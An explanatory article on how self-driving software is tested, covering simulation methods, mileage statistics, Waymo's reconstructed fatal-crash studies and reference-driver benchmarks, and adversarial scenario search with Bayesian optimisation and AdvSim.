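# Simulation and adversarial search for finding failures in self-driving systems

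## Why self-driving software is tested in simulation

A self-driving system combines software, sensors and computers to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in traffic without a human driver. Developers test these systems on closed tracks and public roads, but most of the driving happens in simulation, where the software runs inside a computer model of streets and traffic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and engineers can rerun the same dangerous moment with one detail changed. However, a simulator contains only what its builders put into it or what a learned model picked up from data, so it leaves out some of what happens on real roads.

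The *system under test* is the driving software, or the part of it, that is being tested for failures, and the *ego vehicle* is the vehicle it drives. A *scenario* is a short traffic situation defined by a road layout, starting positions, conditions such as weather and light, and the behaviour of other road users. The *operational design domain* is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. If a robotaxi company operates only on city streets in places where it rarely snows, its safety record is no evidence of how safely its vehicles would drive on icy mountain roads.

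### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four stages. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect lane markings and traffic lights and to list objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction estimates where other road users may go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error in an early stage can cause a failure even when the later stages work correctly. For example, if perception adds a pedestrian to the list half a second late, the car may still hit them even though the planner brakes correctly for every pedestrian on the list.

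Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, used a coarser split into sensing, planning and acting. They noted that engineers can check sensing offline, by comparing the software's output on a large set of recordings with the right answers. Planning is hard to check this way because other drivers respond to what the car does, and a recording holds only their responses to what the car did that day. This difference explains much of the need for simulation. There is also a case for testing the stages together. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, argue that flaws in complex systems routinely occur at poorly specified interfaces between components, where separate tests of each component will miss them.

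The end-to-end alternative replaces the chain with a single neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. This avoids the information lost in reducing sensor data to a hand-designed list of objects, but it leaves engineers fewer intermediate outputs to inspect when something goes wrong. Some designs combine the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one whose components exchange learned numerical summaries and train jointly, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he has an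 obvious interest in the comparison.

### What a simulator feeds in

The kind of simulator that needs the least computation does not simulate sensors. It gives the planner a list of object positions and speeds, as if perception were perfect, so it can test prediction, planning and control but not perception. It cannot test an end-to-end network that takes camera images as input.

A simulation also needs a way to determine how other road users move. In *log replay*, they repeat their movements from a recorded drive, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the car behind follows its recorded path and passes through the ego vehicle. In *closed-loop simulation*, the ego vehicle's actions change what it senses and meets next. For a faithful test of planning, the other drivers should respond too, which requires a model of their behavior.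 Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, found that popular platforms such as SUMO, a traffic simulator, and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or by replay. Such rules capture aggregate traffic flow but are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers vary.

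*Sensor simulation* generates the camera, lidar or radar data that the vehicle would receive in a scene, so it tests perception too. The older method uses a game engine, as CARLA does. O'Kelly and colleagues used Unreal Engine 4 to supply video and range data to an entire driving system. Another method rebuilds a three-dimensional scene from recordings of a real drive. This keeps the look of the actual street, but the quality tends to degrade as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route.

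The newest approach generates the sensor data with a *world model*, a learned model that produces what a vehicle would sense next, given the scene and the vehicle's actions. Waymo (2026) demonstrated its Waymo World Model with a simulation that begins as a replay of a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and then switches to generated camera and lidar images. Developers have only begun to measure how closely such output matches a real street.

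The choice of simulator limits what a test can find. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with drivable lanes still clear. In a bare list of object positions, this is a stationary vehicle with free space beside it, and driving past appears safe. Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, a network that uses general knowledge to interpret images, which can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo (2026), in an August post, described such models as too slow for real-time control, so faster components do the driving. To test whether the system responds to the fire, the simulator has to render it. But realistic graphics don't guarantee realistic traffic, since the cars in a detailed scene may still follow only a few simple rules.

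### How many miles would be enough

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive on real roads and count the crashes. The trouble is that the worst crashes are rare.

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and every mile carries the same unknown probability λ of one. The chance of such a record is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ = ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher than this, a fleet would complete n miles without a death at most 5% of the time. This is different from saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n.

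*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this formula to the death rate on American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died on those roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need roughly 435 million miles, because the bound with one event is about 4.74/n.

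Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers takes fewer miles than showing that it is better. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion. More common events require far fewer miles. A few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

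These numbers looked out of reach when Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, but they look less so now. Waymo reports on its public safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's total is not directly comparable to RAND's 275 million miles, which applies only to a run without any deaths. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities without appreciable snowfall, so the result applies only to those conditions. Most importantly, a company collects this many miles by running the service, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking how to demonstrate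 safety before release.

### Old miles, new software

The 3/n bound assumes that λ is constant, but developers update the software all the time, and an update that fixes one failure can introduce another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the mileage count must restart after a change to even a single line of planning code, because the change may have created a failure that the earlier miles could not have revealed. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safety architectures for autonomous vehicles, likewise treats the statistical evidence as invalid once the code changes.

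A sensible assessor probably doesn't need to be this strict. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after an update as two unknown quantities about which the assessor has partial knowledge. The old miles then count as evidence about the new rate, and they count for more the better the assessor can justify a link between the two rates. One possible link is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. If that subsystem stays the same and catches most errors of the changing software, the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant. But someone has to argue for that case by case, and the argument is weaker when a network has been thoroughly retrained.

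An assessor also cannot rely on a record of steady improvement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that reliability does not necessarily rise with every release, and concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases in its crash statistics, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service to date, but Waymo relies on a separate approval process to judge whether next month's release is safe.

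Simulation is attractive because a developer can put every new version of the software through the same scenarios before it reaches a road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to this as well. Suppose engineers have validated a simulator for one version of the driving software, meaning that its simulated and real accident rates agree to within one in a billion. They then switch to a new version that, with a probability of one in a hundred million, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old version never provoked it, so its accuracy for the old version does not guarantee its accuracy for the new one.

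The argument is correct, but only about guarantees of very low accident rates. It is a much weaker objection to using a simulator to find individual failures, because engineers can check whether each one could happen on a street.

### Rehearsal, search and estimation

Developers use simulators to rehearse known hazards, search for unknown failures, and estimate how often the system would fail on the road. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van can illustrate all three uses. The numbers in this example are invented.

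If the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and starts braking half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, it covers 5 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs about 7 more metres to stop, for a total of about 12 metres.

To test for the hazard, an engineer writes a scenario in which the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, and runs it on each new release. The car stops with about 3 metres to spare. If a later release fails, the engineer finds out before it endangers a pedestrian. The test does not show how the car would handle situations the engineer did not write down. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, made a similar point about the ordinary driving test, which shows that a person can perform certain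 skills but does not prove that the person will drive safely.

A search algorithm varies the gap, the pedestrian's height and walking speed, the position of the van and the angle of the sun, and looks for dangerous combinations. It needs a score to guide it, commonly *time-to-collision*, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. This is 1.5 seconds when our pedestrian appears. The algorithm might find that with a short pedestrian and a low sun, perception takes 0.9 seconds instead of 0.5. The car then travels 9 metres before braking, has 6 metres left, and hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second. This is valuable to know, but the search doesn't show how often such a collision would happen. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm may have varied the wrong things.

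Estimation also requires a *base distribution*, a model of how often each traffic situation and behaviour occurs in ordinary driving. O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability, under this distribution, that a safety score such as the smallest time-to-collision falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose somebody steps out 15 metres ahead of the car once every 10,000 miles, and one in 2,000 of these encounters has the combination of short pedestrian and low sun that leads to a collision. The car would then have one such collision per 20 million miles. If people actually step out three times as often, the true rate is three times as high, even though the car and the simulator are unchanged. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted their base distribution to videos of American highway traffic, so it would not help with pedestrians and vans.

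Rare events also take many runs to measure in simulation. By their formula, plain random sampling needs on the order of 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε, so estimating our probability of one in 2,000 to within 10% takes about 200,000 simulated encounters. Testers can reduce that number with *importance sampling*, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweights the results.

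All of these tasks depend on how the simulator handles the moment the pedestrian appears. If it supplies only a list of object positions, the pedestrian may enter the list as soon as the line of sight opens. A real camera might capture the pedestrian's feet under the van slightly earlier, or lose the whole figure in glare for a few frames. These timing differences matter because, at this speed, the car travels a metre in a tenth of a second.

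Developers usually use the failures that tests expose to improve the software. At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better behaviour for the same events as training data. The retrained software then returns to the simulator, where the Critic checks the fix before Waymo considers a release. A faster loop runs entirely in the simulator, with rewards and penalties for the software's actions. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace the range of situations its cars meet when driving on their own. Training on failures also makes the original tests less informative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that systems can overfit to a set of scenarios. Once the software has trained on a scenario with a pedestrian at 15 metres, passing that scenario again is weak evidence that it can handle a cyclist at 13 metres.

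## Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes and known hazards

Engineers have to know about a hazard before they can set up a simulation of it. Crash records are an obvious source, because every entry describes a situation that has already hurt somebody. But a police file contains only written reports, a sketch of the scene and perhaps some photographs, so someone has to work out the position and speed of each vehicle from moment to moment before the crash can be simulated.

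Waymo commissioned reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where it runs robotaxis. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, then simulated the company's driving system, the Waymo Driver, in the same situations.

### Rebuilding the crashes

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. Public agencies supplied usable files on 92 of them, and at one site the road had since changed too much to simulate. Waymo then kept the 72 crashes in which at least one of the first two parties was a car or other light vehicle without a trailer, on a road that Waymo had mapped and with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. Motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists stayed in the simulations as the other party, but the Waymo Driver never took their place.

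An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, vehicle data recorders or surveillance footage. Its engineers worked out the path and speed of everyone involved and, where they could, the timing of the traffic lights. They did not know that the work was for Waymo or how it would be used. This was a sensible precaution, since engineers estimating a speed from thin evidence might otherwise favour the client.

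Waymo distinguished two roles. The initiator made the first unexpected move, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic, and the responder had to react to it. Waymo replaced one driver at a time with the Waymo Driver, replacing 52 initiators and 39 responders.

Replacing the original responder with the Waymo Driver requires adjusting the timing of the simulation. Suppose the responder was driving 20 mph over the limit. The Waymo Driver keeps to the limit, so it would arrive after the turning car had gone and would be counted as avoiding a crash it never faced. To prevent this, Waymo's researchers worked out how the Waymo vehicle would normally have driven that stretch, then shifted its timing so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, and ran the scene with simulated sensor data. The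 other simulated road user kept going without reacting, even if the real person had braked or swerved.

Waymo ran every simulation five times and reported the worst outcome. If it did not know when a light had turned amber, it tried the possible times in half-second steps and again kept the worst outcome.

### What the Waymo Driver avoided

A "mitigated" crash in these results is one that still happened, but with a lower estimated risk of serious injury.

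| Role taken by the Waymo Driver | Simulations | Avoided | Mitigated | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score for initiators is unsurprising, because the original drivers had run red lights, turned without a sufficient gap or drifted out of their lane. A system that doesn't make these errors avoids the crashes almost by definition. The result is good evidence that the Waymo Driver does not make these human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in different ways from a person.

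In all three unchanged crashes from the responder simulations, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light. In the four mitigated crashes, somebody turned left across its path at the last moment. The benefit varied a lot. In one, the impact speed fell from 43 to 35 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 48% to 37%. In another, the speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk from 11% to 0.7%.

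In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as responder, the Waymo Driver needed no urgent manoeuvre, defined in the paper as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. The paper offers two possible explanations. The original drivers may have been distracted and missed an easy chance to slow down, or the reconstructions may be inaccurate. Placing a car slightly too far away or setting its speed slightly too low would turn a hard case into an easy one. The police files are not good enough to show which explanation is right.

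Other simplifications probably also helped the Waymo Driver. The files rarely recorded the surrounding traffic, so the simulated roads were emptier than the real ones, with fewer vehicles to block the view. The simulated sensors performed at an average level, whereas real sensors sometimes perform worse. The authors concede that the Waymo Driver narrowly avoided some of the intersection crashes, but add that under slightly different conditions it might also have avoided some of the crashes it only mitigated.

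Waymo describes its assumption that other road users don't react as conservative, because real drivers often brake or swerve before a collision. This seems right in most cases, but a reaction can also make things worse. In one head-on case, the Waymo Driver braked and let the oncoming vehicle pass in front of it. If the other driver had noticed the danger and steered back, the two vehicles might have collided.

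Waymo (2021) publicly reported that its system had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes, except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The figure is accurate, but it combines the 52 initiator cases with the harder responder cases.

### An attentive driver as the pass mark

A more basic problem with comparing the Waymo Driver to the people in these files is that all of them crashed. A database of fatal crashes leaves out drivers who met the same left-turning car and braked in time. Even an ordinary driver would probably avoid some of these collisions on a second attempt, so the 82% does not measure an advantage over ordinary drivers.

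Waymo's answer is a simulated human called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it develops. Its response time follows a straight line fitted to data from human drivers:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so NIEON reacts faster to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that drifts. After the reaction delay, the testers simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best outcome. Unlike any real driver, NIEON never looks away from the road and always picks the right direction.

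In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared NIEON with the Waymo Driver in 16 of the Chandler conflicts. These exclude the rear-end crashes and the cases that the Waymo Driver had resolved without urgent action. NIEON started from the speed and position that the Waymo Driver had already chosen, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%.

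A model of an attentive human would also have prevented most of these crashes. The Waymo Driver would have prevented two more, both in one city, which is weak evidence that it is superior. Waymo (2022), which announced the results four years before their formal publication, said the goal was to examine a method, not to set exact specifications.

### From one hazard to thousands of tests

Seventy-two crashes are too few to base a release on, and relying on them alone would risk overfitting. Waymo uses a much larger set to approve software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a testing programme for conflicts that someone else starts and that require urgent braking or steering. The programme does not cover sensor failures or conflicts that the Waymo vehicle starts.

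Engineers build the set by combining types of road user, movements and road features, then discarding combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or that fall outside the operational design domain. They compare the rest with national crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers' crashes and near-crashes, and Waymo's own driving data. When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler to San Francisco, it found that places with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more common in San Francisco. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the road, and one in which a pedestrian jumps out of the back of a double-parked truck.

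Most of the scenarios start on a closed track. Staff drive real vehicles or use mannequins, keep a safe distance and record the sensor data. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in software to make the conflict urgent. They generate the sensor data artificially for conflicts that are too fast to stage or that involve something like a tram.

A single hazard can produce thousands of tests. Suppose a car turns left and blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and an engineer varies five parameters: the ego vehicle's speed, the distance at which the lane becomes blocked, the turning car's speed, the angle of its turn and the position of a parked van that obstructs the view. With six values for each parameter, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 tests. A sixth parameter with six values would raise this to 46,656. These tests all cover the same kind of hazard, so a system could pass every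 one and still fail to recognise a child on a scooter.

The pass rate also depends on which values the engineer picks. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it takes about 24 metres to stop. It therefore fails two of six tests at distances of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres. If the engineer tests 20 to 70 metres instead, the same software fails only one.

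To deal with this, Kusano and colleagues choose representative cases instead of trying every combination. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it matters whether parked cars hide it, but it hardly matters whether the road has three lanes or five. They also check that the tests are neither too easy nor impossible by running NIEON with several response times. If the faster and slower versions fail about equally often in a group of scenarios, they add more scenarios to that group. In my example, a distance of 60 metres would be uninformative because every version would stop in time.

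To pass, the Waymo Driver must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and likely serious injuries. It must do so in each group of related scenarios, as well as overall for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that good results in one kind of conflict can't hide poor results in another. Waymo gives NIEON a faster response in the pedestrian and cyclist tests, which makes them harder to pass. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur in traffic, so the result does not estimate the crash rate.

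The evaluation for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The Waymo Driver passed, but the paper does not give the number of collisions for either the Waymo Driver or its benchmark, so readers cannot tell by how much.

### A more human reference driver

NIEON models the timing of a reaction in some detail but chooses the manoeuvre with hindsight. A newer model, from researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), also simulates the choice. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) bases this model on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. Drivers expect and prefer, among other things, to make progress, stay in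 lane and not crash.

The simulated driver estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows, and it cannot detect very slow growth. It then predicts many possible paths for the vehicle. At first it gives more weight to paths that follow the rules of the road, but it stops doing so once the vehicle breaks them. When the driver's current plan starts to look bad, surprise builds up, and the driver considers new plans only when the total reaches a threshold. It then compares a limited number of them and chooses one. In one run, the car ahead braked hard, and the simulated driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake.

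The model was tuned by hand on two kinds of conflict and then tested with the same settings on a third. One comparison with human drivers used a British driving-simulator experiment in which an oncoming car drifted into the participant's lane. When the car came straight at them at a medium angle, most participants crashed, apparently because they couldn't tell which way it would go. The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs in this condition, and in 51.6% when it could evaluate ten times as many plans. But when the oncoming car entered the lane only partly, the model typically steered at least half a second later than the participants did.

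In June, Waymo (2026) announced that it uses the model, under the name ReD (Reference Driver), to assess how well the Waymo Driver avoids crashes. The company says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and slows down before a conflict arises. The model needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

A more realistic model of a human driver, one that hesitates and sometimes crashes, could be an easier benchmark to beat than NIEON, which benefits from hindsight. Waymo calls ReD a careful and competent driver, but a good fit to ordinary participants in a simulator does not establish that. How hard ReD is to beat depends largely on the settings Waymo uses for its own assessments.

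### The developer as examiner

Waymo chooses the scenarios, runs the simulator, sets the reference driver's reaction time and interprets the results. Kusano and colleagues give an example of how much judgement this involves. A new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one in a group of pedestrian scenarios. Waymo found that the new software braked earlier and harder where the old software had passed close to the pedestrian. It considered the new behaviour more conservative, noted that the release still met the criteria, and changed nothing. This may well have been right, but an outside examiner might have wanted more tests.

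Waymo has several replies. In the Chandler study, it used every crash that met its criteria, and the engineers who reconstructed the crashes did not know who the client was. In the larger programme, Waymo checks the scenarios' difficulty using only NIEON's results, so the check cannot favour scenarios that happen to suit the Waymo Driver. Before starting each driverless service, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, and requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. But it can only do this with targets that are safe to hit, which excludes collisions between cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents collision-avoidance testing as one of several programmes. Waymo has also released research code for the model behind ReD, which outsiders may use for non-commercial research.

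These replies mostly concern whether Waymo ran the tests fairly, rather than whether it tested for the right hazards. Waymo's own data show that it had missed some. Before the San Francisco launch, the company reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. Its existing scenarios, a careful list of known hazards built over years, did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the engineers had not anticipated. Waymo added the missing cases after the review.

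An algorithm that uses the system's earlier results to pick the next test might find some of these gaps sooner. Kusano and colleagues agree that such methods help find unknown failures, but they chose a fixed set of tests so they could compare one release with the next. They leave the search for unknown failures to other programmes.

### Scenarios from written crash reports

The Chandler files describe human crashes, so they contain little about how automated vehicles fail. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, each with a short written account. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) describes a method developed at MIT that uses a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) to turn these reports into simulations.

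They started with 2,295 reports and removed those with redacted accounts or with movements that their simulator could not easily reproduce, such as reversing, which left 235. They sorted these into 20 clusters by road type, vehicle movements, the presence of roadworks and the content of the written account, and generated one scenario for each cluster. The language model first rewrote the account to fit what the simulator could do, then converted it into a road layout, speeds and starting positions. If the first simulation did not end in a collision, the model adjusted the numbers to bring the vehicles closer together.

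Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the road type, movements and roadworks of their cluster. The adjustment step reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the 16 scenarios that went through it. The system under test was a simple car-following rule, far less capable than a commercial driving system. It often hit traffic cones, and in one scenario it braked early and wobbled even though the other car was still at a safe distance.

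This is much faster than having engineers reconstruct each crash, but the link to the real event is weaker. For one cluster, the written accounts contained no useful details, so the language model invented a plausible crash. Four scenarios, all with roadworks, ended in a collision before any adjustment. The language model had added the roadworks to one of them by mistake. That collision still exposed a weakness in the driving rule, but it is not evidence that such a crash had happened on a road.

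## Choosing the next test by Bayesian optimisation

Waymo's release tests stay the same regardless of how the last release performed in them. In *active learning*, the tester instead uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. If the ego vehicle passes a simulated pedestrian with 4 metres to spare, a nearly identical scenario is unlikely to end in a collision, but similar scenarios are worth testing if it passes with 30 centimetres to spare. An *adversarial scenario* is one that an algorithm has chosen or altered to make the system under test fail.

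Bayesian optimisation is a common way to search for failures when each test is slow and the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. It combines a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of tests not yet run, with an *acquisition rule*, which uses those predictions to pick the next test.

### Predicting the results of untested scenarios

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For each untested setting x it gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar results, and a function called the kernel defines how quickly the similarity fades. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses the squared exponential kernel:

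k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the standard deviation before any tests, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far the influence of one test reaches. Let m be the predicted result before any tests, y the results so far, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings, and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each of them. If the results contain no random noise, the predictions are:

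μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

After a single test, these reduce to μ = m + ρ(y − m) and σ = s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the tested and untested settings.

In an invented example, a car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle. The only parameter is that car's speed, and the result is the clearance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles. Before any tests, the model predicts a clearance of 3.0 metres at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the length scale is 3 metres per second. The first test, at 10 metres per second, gives a clearance of 2.0 metres. At 10.4 metres per second the correlation with this result is 0.99, so the model now predicts 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2. At 20 metres per second the correlation is almost zero, so the prediction stays at 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 1.5.

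### Picking the next test

One acquisition rule picks the setting with the lowest value of μ − 2σ, a pessimistic estimate of the clearance. For 10.4 metres per second this is 2.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 metres, and for 20 metres per second it is 3.0 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.0 metres. The rule therefore picks 20 metres per second, even though the expected clearance is larger there. Without the 2σ term, it would pick 10.4 metres per second, where a test would add very little information because the uncertainty is already small.

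If the test at 20 metres per second gives 3.2 metres, the uncertainty around that speed drops sharply, and the search moves to untested speeds in between, such as 15 metres per second, where the pessimistic estimate is still about zero. If the test gives 0.4 metres instead, the search stays close to 20 metres per second to look for a collision. The multiplier of σ controls the balance between exploring unknown settings and following up on dangerous ones.

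Another common rule, expected improvement, asks by how much the next test would beat the smallest clearance so far, on average, counting a worse result as zero. If that smallest clearance is d, the expected improvement is:

EI(x) = (d − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (d − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. With d = 2.0 metres, the expected improvement is about 0.08 metres at the lower speed and 0.23 at the higher one, so the higher speed is also the next test under this rule.

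### The McGill study

Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek (2019), at McGill University, used Bayesian optimisation to test a driving network in *Generating adversarial driving scenarios in high-fidelity simulators*. Their lab's project page presents such scenarios as a preliminary assessment that complements driving on roads.

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up in which the ego vehicle makes an unprotected right turn in CARLA, with one other vehicle and one pedestrian nearby. A Gaussian process predicts the minimum distance between the ego vehicle and the others. CARLA then runs the scenario with the highest expected improvement, and the new distance updates the model. The system under test was an end-to-end network that drove from camera images, so the search could exploit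 errors in perception as well as in driving.

It is a little less clear what the search varied. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes what appears to be this study as optimising a policy by which the other road users react to what they observe. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) describes the parameters as high-level routes. Both descriptions suggest that the search adjusted a few numbers governing behaviour instead of setting each path point by point. Such a search would suit Bayesian optimisation, which works best with few parameters.

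The search exposed weaknesses in poorly trained driving policies and raised their risk of hitting simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The demonstration was small, however, and Wang and colleagues count only two scenarios with two other road users. It shows that the method can find failures in a weak network on a few stretches of simulated road, but it is little evidence of how well the method would do against a mature driving system in varied traffic.

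### Altering recorded traffic

AdvSim, developed at Uber's self-driving division and two Canadian universities, starts from recordings of real drives. Wang and colleagues had 5,000 of these, each 25 seconds long, from several North American cities. They kept one six-second scene from each suitable recording, choosing moments when other traffic was close to the recording vehicle's possible paths, and set aside 409 of these scenes for evaluation.

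For each scene, AdvSim usually picks the closest vehicle whose path it can change. It varies the vehicle's acceleration and steering at each time step, and can also change its starting state, for example by turning its heading up to 45 degrees. A simple mechanical model turns these values into a path that a car could drive. AdvSim samples 200,000 candidate paths and discards any that leave the road, hit another road user, or would hit the recording vehicle on the route its human driver actually took. That route therefore remains free of collisions in the altered scene, but this does not guarantee that the resulting traffic is plausible.

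The lidar data then have to match the new path. Each laser pulse stops at the first surface it hits, so moving a bus also changes which surfaces behind it the lidar can detect. AdvSim first deletes the vehicle's points from its old position and fills the gap with simulated measurements of the background. It then renders the vehicle in its new position, using a library of vehicle shapes built from real data. Finally, it compares distances along each laser direction and deletes the recorded points that the vehicle now hides, such as those on a pedestrian standing behind it.

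The driving system receives one second of this lidar data and plans a path for the next five seconds. AdvSim scores the plan by how dangerous it is and how far it departs from the human driver's route. Most of the experiments leave out a third component, for discomfort and traffic violations. To raise the score, the search uses a Gaussian process and picks the setting with the highest predicted score plus a multiple of the uncertainty, the reverse of the rule for small clearances. The first 20 of the 75 tests per scene only give the Gaussian process initial data.

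The choice of score makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced their score with the closest distance to the ego vehicle, the measure used in the McGill study, the search produced collisions in 13.5% of scenes instead of 32.0%. This is probably because cars in neighbouring lanes routinely pass within a metre of each other, so a search that rewards closeness may waste tests on harmless passes.

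### Failure rates in four driving systems

Wang and colleagues tested four research systems, altering one vehicle in each scene. The collision rates below are the share of scenes in which the system's five-second plan hit another road user.

| System | Design | Recorded scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL | Network that outputs a path directly, trained to imitate human drivers | 20.4% | 25.2% |
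| NMP | End-to-end network that also outputs detections and predictions | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | Modular system with a separate planner | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | End-to-end network that predicts which areas other road users will occupy | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of about 136%, not the "over 200%" that the paper reports.

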